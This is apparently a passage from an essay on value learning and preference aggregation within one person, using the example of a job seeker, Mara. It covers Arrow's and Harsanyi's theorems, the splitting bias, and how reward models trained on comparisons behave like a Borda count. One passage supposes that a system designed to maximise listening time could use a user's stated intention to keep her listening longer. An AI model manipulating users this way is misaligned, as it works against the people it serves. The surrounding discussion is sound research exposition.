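| Frankfurt's higher-order desires | Excluded | Excluded |
| Watson's judgements of worth | Excluded | Excluded if she judges it worthless, but not if she is only ashamed |
| Sen's ranking of rankings | Ranked low | Ranked low |
| Bernheim and Rangel's choices | Counted if the addict always takes the drug | Counted if she always picks the job with the best craft |

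Most people would want an assistant to resist the craving without dismissing the craft, but none of the four tests reliably does both. In Frankfurt's terms, both cases combine a desire with a wish to be free of it, so no test based only on this structure can distinguish them. Watson's test comes closest, since Mara might admit on reflection that good work is worth doing, but it fails if her upbringing also shaped her judgement of what is worth doing. Value-learning proposals that adjust what they learn to fit a person's wishes about their own values face the same difficulty.

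The cases differ in where the rejection comes from and what would happen if the person acted on it. The addict probably rejects the drug because of the harm it does, and would reject it more firmly after learning more. Mara rejects her craft because of something her parents said, and might stop rejecting it after meeting people who take pride in their work and aren't vain. An assistant could ask her why she disowns the wish and whether she would give a friend the same advice. Until she answers, treating her disapproval as evidence about how much weight craft deserves would be safer than setting the weight to zero. This relies on a judgement about which reasons are good, and neither her choices nor her higher-order desires supply it.

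### Learning from engagement

Systems that learn from engagement, such as how long someone watches or listens, already have to distinguish between these kinds of desire. In 2022 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a model in which media users have two decision-making systems, one that deliberates and one that acts on impulse. People may keep watching because the content is good or because it is hard to stop. Even a platform that wanted to make its users happy could therefore misjudge their happiness if it measured engagement. Longer sessions could leave users better or worse off, depending on how the platform changed its content.

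*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* builds on that model and studies how a deliberating user could steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. Suppose Mara is the listener in its music example. She gets 10 from each calm recommendation and 8 from each of the distracting singer's songs, and she values each step at a fraction d of the one before. If she accepts the singer's songs, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses the first one, she gets nothing at that step, but the algorithm learns what she wants and she gets 10 from then on. Refusing is worthwhile only if 10d exceeds 8, so d must be above 0.8.

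The paper expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − d), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she has to look. Here the horizon must exceed 10 / (10 − 8) = 5. If the singer's songs were worth 9 to her, it would have to exceed 10. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting option is almost as good as the one she wants. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she accepts everything, and the algorithm has no reason to stop recommending the singer.

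This threshold applies when most other users like the recommendations that best serve the algorithm's objective. If enough users share Mara's aim, the algorithm starts with calm music simply because they are known to be ready to refuse, and she gives up nothing.

A button for expressing disinterest would also help, even if pressing it were slightly annoying. Suppose pressing it lowers her utility by 1, and the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long as calm music does. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can signal her aim with the button and still listen to some of the songs instead of refusing them all.

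These results come from a mathematical model with two kinds of content. It assumes that users know what each kind is worth to them, and that the algorithm correctly predicts how each type of user behaves and responds to that behavior perfectly. Real users may not know that the system learns from the songs they refuse, so their burden could be heavier.

Using the user's original intention as the standard of success, as the model does, is reasonable for a working afternoon. But in the evening Mara might open the same service to hear the singer, so a system that learned to suppress those songs altogether would remove something she values. The system could ask her at the start of each session what she wants. That would work well if it were designed to serve her intention, but a system designed to maximise listening time could use her answer to keep her there longer.

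## Combining conflicting rankings within one person

Suppose Mara has confirmed that family time, income and craft are three separate components of her values. The assistant still needs a rule for combining their rankings, and an obvious one is to prefer whichever of two jobs ranks higher on most components. If job A ranks above B on family time and craft, B above C on family time and income, and C above A on income and craft, this rule produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses the same three rankings, with voters in place of components, to explain the "paradox of voting" that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785.

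An assistant that compares the jobs two at a time, keeping the winner each time, can reach any of the three answers, because the job it introduces last always wins. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

Giving the components unequal weights doesn't help much. If each has less than half the total weight, any two outweigh the third, so the cycle remains. If one has more than half, its ranking decides every comparison.

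### Arrow's theorem for components

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority rule. Arrow was interested in groups of people, but we can restate the conditions of the theorem for components that each rank all the options:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of component rankings.
- **Ordering:** the aggregate is always a complete ranking, never a cycle.
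- **Weak Pareto:** if every component ranks X above Y, so does the aggregate.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the aggregate's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the components rank X and Y. (The condition on choices from menus that Kalai and colleagues use has the same name but is different.)
- **Non-dictatorship:** no component always gets its way, whatever the other rankings are.

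With three or more options, no rule satisfies all five. Majority rule violates ordering, and ranking the jobs by family time alone violates non-dictatorship.

The Borda count violates independence. At first it gives each of Mara's jobs three points. Suppose she then learns that C pays less than A, so her income ranking changes from B, C, A to B, A, C. The totals become four for A, three for B and two for C. A now ranks above B instead of tying with it, although nothing about A or B has changed.

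Several economists have applied Arrow's theorem to individuals, as May did in 1954 to explain circular choices. In 1986 David Kelsey used the same kind of problem to defend Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best. If Mara can't construct a transitive overall ranking, she could still take the first job with enough evenings at home, enough pay and sufficiently interesting work. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause also applied the theorem to individuals in 1986, in an essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. Vienneau (2010) explains in *Faustian Agents* that Krause uses "character" to mean how a person chooses among their conflicting rankings. On this view, two people with identical components can want different things because they combine them differently, so a value learner has to learn the rule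 for combining the components as well as the components themselves.

### Which combinations of rankings are possible

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a person weighing moral values, partly because it's inappropriate to assume unrestricted domain, the condition that every combination of rankings must be allowed for. A voter who prefers A to B could have preferred B to A, but a moral standard can rank the same options in only one way. Similarly, if the salaries of A, B and C are fixed, so is their ranking by salary. Hurley's argument relies on supervenience, the principle that two options can't differ in value without differing in some other way.

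Arrow's reason for requiring an unrestricted domain was that we may have to choose a rule before we know the rankings. The assistant's designer is in the same position, because they don't know which jobs or users the assistant will deal with. Binder (2014) similarly defends an unrestricted domain in *Plural identities and preference formation*, arguing that a procedure should work for different people.

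This is a good reason to want a rule that covers many cases, but it makes independence harder to defend. If the combinations of rankings belong to different people, independence requires any two people whose components rank A and B the same way to also rank them the same way overall. Mara and a colleague might both rank A higher for family time and craft and B higher for income, yet the colleague might care far more about money. A designer could reasonably use one method for both people and let it give different answers.

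Some versions of the theorem avoid comparing different sets of rankings. They replace independence with neutrality, which requires that if each component ranks X against Y as it ranks Z against W, the aggregate must also treat the two pairs alike. Suppose one job is better than another for family time and craft but pays $50,000 less, while a third job has the same two advantages over a fourth but pays $50 less. Neutrality requires Mara to resolve both conflicts the same way, which is unreasonable because the sizes of the differences matter. Hurley argued that these versions conflict with supervenience too.

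How far Hurley's argument extends depends on what we count as a component. If the component is "salary", the facts about the jobs fix its ranking, but if it is "what Mara wants from her work", the ranking can change as Mara changes, even when the jobs stay the same.

The division can also rule out some combinations of rankings. A 2019 version of Binder's paper distinguishes a narrow and a broad reading of what counts as a part of someone's identity. On the narrow reading, "Buddhist" and "Christian" are separate parts with separate rankings, so one person could have both. On the broad reading, they are alternative rankings within one part, such as religious belief, and a person can have only one at a time.

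Suppose Mara is drawn both to the security of a permanent post and to the independence of freelance work. On the narrow reading, security and independence are two conflicting components that the rule must combine. On the broad reading, "way of working" is one component with a single ranking, so Mara has to settle the conflict before the rule can be applied. The broad reading doesn't remove the problem, because Arrow's theorem applies to as few as two components and the same problem could arise within the broad one.

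### Unanimity and independence

The Pareto condition seems better justified for components than for people. A critic of a social decision can say that something besides people's preferences matters, such as their rights. But if something else matters to Mara, we can add it to her list of components. Once the list is complete, nothing can count against a job that is better on every component.

But the condition is reliable only if the assistant has listed the right components. If it has overlooked Mara's wish to live near her parents, the agreement of the other three components doesn't show that she would prefer the job. Including a fear that she disowns could also prevent an agreement that she would otherwise accept.

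Independence has weaker support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of the main arguments for it. Arrow argued that we can observe people's preferences only among available options, but the assistant can ask Mara about imaginary jobs. The other argument is that rules without independence encourage strategic voting. For example, under a Borda count a voter can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last. Strategic voting isn't a concern with Mara's considerations, and if she misreported them herself, she would mislead only her own assistant. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) blames logical positivism's influence on economics for Arrow's decision to impose the condition.

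Still, independence exposes a fault in the Borda count. When C's pay fell below A's, A moved from two places below B to one place below, so the count treated the pay gap between A and B as smaller, even though it hadn't changed. Places in a ranking are a poor substitute for knowing how much better one option is than another, and with one person we can often get that information directly.

### When one component always decides

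Dictatorship is objectionable in politics because it ignores people who have a claim to be heard. Mara's interest in craft can't be wronged in this way because it isn't a person. If she refuses any job that requires her to defraud customers, however good it is otherwise, then morality is a dictator in Arrow's sense, and many people would call this integrity. If office colour were the dictator instead, she might give up half her salary for an office with blue walls. The two cases have the same formal structure, so the objection to the second must depend on which component is the dictator.

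The objection also depends on how finely we divide her values. If we split morality into honesty, fairness and loyalty, a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must let a single component prevail in every conflict. Even if that component is a moral one, it must always override the other two. Kelsey discussed how counter-intuitive this kind of result becomes when the objectives are very narrow. If we instead merge all her values into one component, "what is best for Mara", that component is a dictator by definition, but an unobjectionable one.

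Binder's 2014 paper examines what happens when components leave some pairs unranked. It first assumes that:

- the aggregate is transitive, though it may be incomplete;
- for every pair of options, at least one component can settle the matter when the others don't rank the pair;
- gaining support never harms an option, whatever happens to the rest.

With at least two components, at least three options and an unrestricted domain, one component then determines the whole aggregate ranking, including which options it leaves unranked. Suppose family time is the dictator, and Mara can't say whether A's free evenings or another job's long holidays are better for her family. The aggregate must leave those two jobs unranked, even if the one with long holidays is better for both income and craft. This is worse than ordinary dictatorship, in which the other components can break ties.

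Binder then requires something fairer, that any component can settle a pair when all the others are silent. With four or more options, this can produce a cycle from only two components. Suppose Mara is comparing four jobs:

| Better job | Worse job | Component that ranks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| W | X | Family time (both are near home) |
| X | Y | Craft (both are teaching jobs) |
| Y | Z | Family time (both are abroad) |
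| Z | W | Craft (both are research jobs) |

Neither component ranks any other pair, perhaps because jobs at home and abroad affect her family too differently to compare, and teaching and research involve different skills. Her components don't disagree about any pair, yet their combined rankings form a cycle.

Binder avoids contradiction by restricting the domain to sets of rankings in which, if one component ranks X above Y and one ranks Y above Z, some component ranks X above Z. The aggregate can then place one option above another whenever at least one component does so and none disagrees, and the result is always transitive. Mara's original three rankings satisfy this restriction, but they disagree about every pair, so the rule leaves all three jobs unranked and doesn't help her choose.

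### Comparing strengths across considerations

Arrow's framework uses only rankings because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. That argument doesn't apply within a single person. Mara can compare two of her own values by considering whether she would give up an evening a week with her family for $10,000 a year.

Measuring the strength of preference within each component isn't enough. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that an impossibility result remains even with cardinal utilities, unless we can also compare them with one another. Suppose gambles give the following utilities, with each component's worst job at 0 and its best at 1:

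| Component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family time | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Craft | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total, equal weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Total, family time doubled | 2.5 | 2 | 1.8 |

C wins with equal weights and A wins if family time counts double. The assistant could ask Mara whether she cares more about going from the least family time to the most among these jobs or from the lowest income to the highest, and by how much. Her answers would supply the exchange rates missing from the gambles.

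A less demanding method uses grades. Suppose Mara grades A as excellent for family time, acceptable for craft and poor for income. She grades B as good for family time, poor for craft and excellent for income, and C as poor for family time, excellent for craft and acceptable for income. These grades match her rankings. If we compare the jobs by their middle grades, B wins with "good", while A and C get "acceptable". Median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, because new information about C can't change the grades of A and B.

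The method assumes that "good" means the same thing for each consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people may apply very different thresholds, their grades contain no more information than their rankings. One person is more likely than a crowd to use grades consistently, but Mara might still have strict standards for craft and generous ones for pay.

### Harsanyi's theorem

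John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, the aggregate has to be a weighted sum. Suppose each of Mara's components ranks gambles by expected utility and so does her overall preference. Suppose also that whenever every component is indifferent between two gambles, she is indifferent overall. Her overall utility then has the form

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x) + constant

The indifference assumption means U can depend only on the three component utilities. If we mix two gambles, each component's expected utility is the corresponding average of its values for the two gambles, and the same is true of U. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights can all be positive if a gamble that is better for one component and no worse for the others is always better overall.

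Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility because it uses utilities and applies to one fixed set of components. It allows the weights to differ from person to person.

The assumption about indifference is questionable. Consider two coin flips between jobs that are equally good for craft. In the first, heads gives Mara a job that is good for both family time and pay, and tails gives her one that is bad for both. In the second, heads gives her good family time with bad pay, and tails gives her the reverse. Each component has a 50% chance of a good result in both gambles, so Harsanyi's assumption requires her to be indifferent. But she might sensibly prefer the second because it guarantees her either good family time or good pay. She has to live with the whole outcome, so it matters which results occur together, and a weighted sum of the component utilities can't represent that.

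Even if we accept the assumptions, the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and their sizes still depend on the units, as in the driver's choice of route.

The assistant may also be unable to infer the weights from Mara's preferences about her three jobs. Suppose each component again has evenly spaced utilities of 2, 1 and 0. If family time has twice the weight of income and twice the weight of craft, the totals for A, B and C are 5, 4 and 3. If only family time matters, they are 2, 1 and 0. Each total is lower by 3, so Mara would make the same choices among these jobs in both cases, even if the choices involved gambles. To tell the two cases apart, the assistant would have to ask about other jobs.

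### Leaving the conflict unresolved

Arrow and Harsanyi both assume that a rational chooser ends up with a complete ranking. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, observes that Arrow's assumption requires people to resolve conflicts of value before they choose, and questions whether rationality demands this of individuals or groups. Richard Bradley denies that rational preferences must be complete, in a paper that Binder, Codognato and colleagues (2015) summarise in *Individual and Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. He replaces completeness and transitivity with a weaker requirement that rules out cycles containing a strict preference. Mara would meet this requirement if she left the three jobs unranked, but not if she followed the majority cycle.

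A person can rule out some options even when their conflict is unresolved. In Levi's theory, they may choose an option only if it is best under at least one weighting they haven't ruled out. Suppose a fourth offer, D, scores 0.9 for each component on the scale from 0 to 2. None of Mara's other offers is better than D on every component, so the unanimity rule can't exclude it. Levi's rule excludes it because, if the weights add up to 1, D always scores 0.9 while the average score of A, B and C is always 1, so at least one of them scores higher than D. Any of those three could still be best if Mara hasn't ruled out any weightings.

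The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. If a small bonus wouldn't settle Mara's choice between jobs A and B, the jobs aren't tied, and one explanation is that they can't be compared. To argue against this explanation, Chang imagines B getting worse in small steps until it is plainly worse than A. The jobs are then comparable, and it is hard to believe that one small step could have made them so.

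This argument is weakened by its resemblance to the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. "Better than" may be vague, with no precise point at which A becomes the better job. Mara's hesitation would look the same whether the jobs were on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ranked.

The distinction could still affect what the assistant does. Further questions may help if Mara hasn't thought enough about her exchange rates, but if the jobs are on a par, there may be no hidden rate to find. Chang holds that a person can then create a new reason to favour one option by committing to it. An assistant that picked a job at random would prevent Mara from doing this. Some people may also reject the question. Binder mentions Joseph Raz's point that many parents regard ranking their children against sums of money as inconsistent with being a parent. Mara could feel this way and still accept a job that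 takes some of her evenings.

An open conflict creates a risk when choices are made in sequence. Suppose Mara has job A with a $500 bonus and regards job B as neither better nor worse. The assistant could permissibly move her to B, and later back to A without the bonus, leaving her $500 poorer for nothing. It can avoid this by remembering which jobs she has given up and refusing to move her to one that, compared with any of those, is worse for one component and no better for the others.

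## How splitting or merging components changes the result

Two designers can use the same aggregation rule and still pick different jobs for Mara if they divide her values differently. The rules most sensitive to splitting and merging are those that give each component a fixed amount of influence just for being on the list.

### Counting a component twice

The Borda count gives each of Mara's jobs three points when family time, income and craft each count once. Counting any one of them twice breaks the tie:

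| Component counted twice | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | Three-way tie |
| Family time | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Income | 3 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Craft | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |

A designer can count the same value twice without noticing. Someone who lists "time with her children" and "time with her parents" as separate components has counted family time twice if both rank the jobs in the order A, B, C.

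The effect is harder to predict when the parts disagree. Suppose Mara would see her children most in job A, then B, then C, but her parents most in B, then A, then C. She cares more about seeing her children, so her ranking for family time as a whole is still A, B, C. If the assistant lists the two parts separately, A gets four points, B five and C three. Splitting family time makes B the winner, even though A is the best job for family time.

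To merge income and craft into one "career" component, the assistant needs a single ranking of the jobs for it. If career mostly means income, the ranking is B, C, A, and B wins the Borda count when family time is the only other component. If career mostly means craft, the ranking is C, A, B, and A wins. If the assistant combines income and craft by their own Borda count, the ranking is C, B, A, and the three-way tie remains.

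Other rules have the same weakness. Under majority rule, splitting family time into three parts that agree would give it three of the five votes, and those three votes would decide every comparison. Median grading picked B when each component had one grade, but it picks A if the grades for family time appear three times. Exact duplicates don't change the result under the unanimity rule, but splitting a component into parts that disagree can leave more pairs unranked, because every part has to agree.

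### Rescaled utilities

Utilities avoid the problem if they are all on one scale. Suppose Mara judges the jobs by only two components, income and home life, which covers everything about where she would live:

| Component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home life | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Income | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 11 |

C wins. If we split home life into the neighbourhood (worth 6, 0 and 4) and closeness to her parents (worth 4, 0 and 0), the totals are still 10, 9 and 11. No further split can change them, because a sum doesn't depend on how we group its terms.

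These totals assume that a point of home life is worth the same to Mara as a point of income. An assistant that doesn't know her exchange rates might normalise the components instead, for example by rescaling each so that its worst job scores 0 and its best scores 1. The division then matters:

| Components, each rescaled from 0 to 1 | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home life, income | 1 | 1 | 1.18 | C |
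| Neighbourhood, closeness to parents, income | 2 | 1 | 1.44 | A |

Rescaling reduces home life's range from 10 to 1. Splitting home life gives two parts with ranges of 6 and 4, and rescaling gives each part a range of 1, so together they count for twice as much against income as home life did.

In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed a different normalisation for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. They rescale each theory's utilities to have the same variance, which they argue gives the theories equal influence. The variance depends on all the options, whereas the range depends only on the best and the worst. But normalising by variance protects against splitting no better than normalising by range. If we rescale Mara's components to a variance of 1 across the three jobs and set each one's lowest score to 0, the totals for A, B and C with two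 components are 2.43, 2.33 and 2.79, so C wins. When home life is split in two, the totals become 4.53, 2.33 and 3.42, so A wins.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had in mind a setting where each theory is also weighted by the person's confidence in it. Someone who distinguishes two versions of a theory would divide that confidence between the versions. The assistant could similarly give each half of home life half of the original weight, and in this example C would win again under either normalisation.

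That isn't always enough, because normalisation also erases the difference in size between the parts. Suppose the assistant separates street noise, a minor drawback of C worth −1, from the rest of home life, worth 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. The sum is the same as before. After rescaling from 0 to 1, though, noise has the same range as the rest of home life. Even with half the weight on each part, the totals are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.03 for C, so B wins because of noise that Mara barely minds.

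Normalised scores also depend on which jobs are available. In the two-component version, suppose Mara receives a fourth offer, D, worth 0 for home life and −9 for income. She would never take it, but it doubles the range of income and so halves the gaps between the other three jobs' normalised income scores. The totals for A, B and C become 1.5, 1 and 1.29, and A replaces C as the winner. Doubling the weight on income would correct this, but people don't reliably make such corrections themselves. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports that people adjusted their weights when the ranges changed, but by less than the theory requires.

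The division therefore matters when a rule gives every component equal weight or rescales each one separately. The Borda count does both, since it replaces each component's utilities with evenly spaced points. If the assistant instead adds utilities at Mara's own exchange rates, the division doesn't change the result. For example, if home life has weight w and consists of parts p and q, then w(p + q) = wp + wq. The weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem requires has this property, as long as each part keeps the weight of the whole and isn't rescaled.

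### Components that bargain

Another way to avoid exchange rates is to treat the components as parties in a negotiation. The standard solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The parties don't need a common scale, because multiplying one party's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger and the chosen outcome stays the same. But without a common scale, something else has to determine how much influence each party has, and in Nash's solution it is the number of parties.

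Suppose Mara has 12 free hours a week, and her assistant divides them between her children, her parents and her craft by Nash's rule. If every hour adds the same value to a component, and no component gets any hours without an agreement, each gets four hours. If the assistant merges her children and parents into "family", family and craft get six hours each. Splitting family's share equally gives her children and her parents three hours each. Craft gains two hours from the merger, although what Mara cares about hasn't changed.

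Game theorists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or Harsanyi paradox, after a discussion in John Harsanyi's 1977 book. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, by Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, gives the general formula. If p groups divide one dollar, each member of a group of c people receives 1/(p × c). Three separate people get a third each. If two of them merge, they get a quarter each and the outsider gets half. The paper shows that several solutions from different parts of game theory lead to this division, so the paradox doesn't depend on one formula in negotiations of this kind.

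Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports Chae and Heidhues's explanation that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga restores the lost rights by letting each group make proposals in proportion to its size. In one example, three people can produce more together than apart. When two of them bargain as one unit under the usual rules, each one's expected share falls from 1.135 to 1.125. With proportional rights, it rises to 1.167.

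Even without such a change, merging can sometimes help. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that it never helps when nothing can happen without everyone's agreement, but that it can in other situations. The paradox also assumes that the merged parties act as one. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, describes two people who would get half the money between them if they bargained separately, but only a third if a single representative bargained for both. Imai points out that people in a real coalition could agree to share their gains and still bargain as individuals. In earlier work with Watanabe on the simplest case, where each person's utility is proportional to their money, allowing such agreements removed the paradox. Mara's components can't make them, so whoever writes the software decides whether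 "family" bargains as one component or two.

Counting members instead of groups still leaves that choice. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions in which a group of size c has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is zero or more. At α = 0, each group counts once, and family and craft get six hours each. At α = 1, each member counts once, and family gets eight hours to craft's four, as it did before the merger. Values in between give intermediate results. But to use any α above zero, the assistant has to know how many members "family" has. It could count two (children and parents) or count each relative.

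### Do stated weights depend on the division?

If exchange rates make the division irrelevant, the assistant could ask Mara for her weights. But this works only if her answers don't depend on how the assistant divides her values, and there is evidence that they would.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes in value trees, which are diagrams that break a decision into objectives and the objectives into attributes. Each tree had three objectives and between three and six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that contained more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several ways of asking for weights, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options than when people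 weighted each attribute directly.

Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to recall. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes another explanation, that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes they are shown and then adjust too little. The paper uses this idea to build a model for estimating and correcting the bias.

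A small bias of this kind could change which job the assistant accepts. Take the utilities that Mara's gambles gave in the previous section: 1, 0.5 and 0 for family time, 0, 1 and 0.8 for income, and 0.5, 0 and 1 for craft. Suppose her true weights are 36% for family time and 32% each for income and craft, and that she adjusts only halfway from an equal split:

| | Weight on family time | A | B | C |
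|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 36% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Stated, three components | 35% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Stated, family time split in two | 43% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With four components, she starts from 25% each. Her true weight for each half of family time is 18%, so she reports 21.5%, halfway between 25% and 18%. The two halves add up to 43%, which is enough for A to win.

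But the experiment doesn't establish which weights are right. When the assistant mentions Mara's parents separately, she may realise that she had been thinking only of her children, in which case her higher weight for family time is an improvement. If she just gives some weight to every item she sees, the lower weight is more accurate. The assistant could ask about family time both as a whole and in parts. If the answers don't match, it could ask her to judge complete jobs that differ in pay and in time with her parents, since judgements of whole options showed less bias. They still showed some, so exchange rates from a questionnaire still depend partly on how the components are split.

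### What reward models do with hidden criteria

Most reward models learn from comparisons rather than stated weights. When something missing from the model's input influences those comparisons, the training objective leads the learned scores to rank the options by Borda count.

The model gives each option x a score r(x), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into predictions of which option will win each comparison. Training adjusts the scores to fit the observed comparisons, with a small penalty, λ, that keeps them from growing without limit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the fitted scores satisfy the following equation for every option:

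observed average win rate of x = predicted average win rate of x + λ × r(x)

An option with a higher score has both a higher predicted win rate and a larger penalty term, so the right-hand side ranks the options in the same order as their scores. The left-hand side, which is the average win rate, must rank them in that order too. This average is a Borda count because it measures how often an option beats the others.

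If different criteria decide different comparisons, each criterion's weight in this Borda count is the share of comparisons it decides. Suppose family time decides half of Mara's answers, and income and craft decide a quarter each. On average, A then beats 1.25 of the other two jobs, B beats 1 and C beats 0.75. These are the totals for counting family time twice, divided by four. This can happen even if nobody lists any components, for example if Mara answered most of the questions with her children in the room.

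How developers divide a value can affect these shares. In the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues examined, people chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. If Anthropic had split harmlessness into two criteria, such as avoiding violence and protecting privacy, and collected as many comparisons for each as for helpfulness, people would have chosen based on harmlessness in two thirds of the comparisons.

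Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Comparisons used in training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
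| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They didn't test other mixtures, but the large gap between the first two rows suggests that the proportions matter a great deal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces an option's utility under each criterion with its percentile, roughly the share of options it beats, which is another way of normalising each component separately. In their example, most users of a college advice chatbot slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, while a minority would benefit greatly from the information. The learned scores are higher for answers that leave out the grants, although mentioning them would do more good on average.

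More data wouldn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. If only one consideration decides each of Mara's answers, the assistant has to learn her exchange rates another way. If she weighs everything before each answer, the problem doesn't arise, because the comparisons reflect her overall ranking.

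Their own method estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, which can reveal that the scores depend on something hidden. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A rule like this should be less sensitive to how often each criterion appears, because it depends mainly on the criterion on which a response does worst. The method doesn't show how many criteria there are, since either two or ten could produce a wide range.

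### Duplicate options and duplicate components

Voting theorists mostly use "clone" for similar candidates, but in Mara's case a clone is usually a duplicated component. The two problems need different solutions, though both affect the Borda count.

Suppose a second agency advertises job B under another name, so Mara has four offers, two of them identical. If a tie earns half a point, the Borda count gives A five points, each copy of B four and a half, and C four. Her components haven't changed, but A now wins because family time and craft both rank it above B, and A earns those points once for each copy. Counting each copy of B as half an opponent and ignoring the comparison between the two copies would restore the three-way tie.

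Procaccia and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. They prove that the standard training method isn't robust to near-identical responses, but that a weighted version is. They weight each actual response by the share of the space of all possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other actual response, so a response with many close neighbours gets less weight.

Procaccia and colleagues used AI-written descriptions of Paris to illustrate how near-copies can change the result. A language model played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, the romance descriptions had the highest average score in the original data, but adding near-copies of some descriptions put the art descriptions first. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores both times. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators,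 and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

A method that assigns weights to the options wouldn't stop family time from counting twice. If half of Mara's answers reflect family time, removing duplicate jobs doesn't change that share.

### Weighting components by similarity

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops a method for benchmarks that combine many tests of an AI model. The method treats each test as a voter and is meant to keep a near-copy of a test from favouring the models that do well on it. The same approach could work for components if similar components shared their weight.

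One method places the voters in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. It then draws a ball of radius r around each voter and, where balls overlap, divides the shared volume equally among the voters whose balls contain it. A voter's weight is its share of the total volume covered.

Suppose r is 1, and that income and craft are far from each other and from everything else. The weights then depend on how far apart the assistant places "time with her children" and "time with her parents":

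| Distance between the two parts of family time | Weight of each part | Family time in total | Income and craft, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 17.7% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| 2 or more | 25% | 50% | 25% |

These figures place the components along a line. The weights change gradually with similarity, so the assistant no longer has to decide whether family time is one value or two. A small mistake about similarity causes only a small error in the weights, but when the jobs are nearly tied, even a small error can change which one ranks first.

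Procaccia and colleagues' method for weighting responses lacks this smoothness. In one of their examples, a response has a weight of 0.375. After they add a near-copy, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is still close to 0.375, which is enough for learning a reward function. But Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to treating nearly identical things so differently.

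Berriaud and Wattenhofer also found that some reasonable requirements conflict. Ideally, a group of near-copies would have the same total weight as a single original, and components in symmetrical positions would have equal weights. Suppose Mara's values are income and three closely related parts of family time. If the three parts are equally similar to each other, each should get a sixth of the total weight. If two of them are much more alike than the third, those two should get an eighth each and the third a quarter. As all three become more alike, the two situations become almost indistinguishable, but their weights stay far apart. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore give up the requirement about total weight and ask only that adding a near-copy have almost no effect on the weights of distant components.

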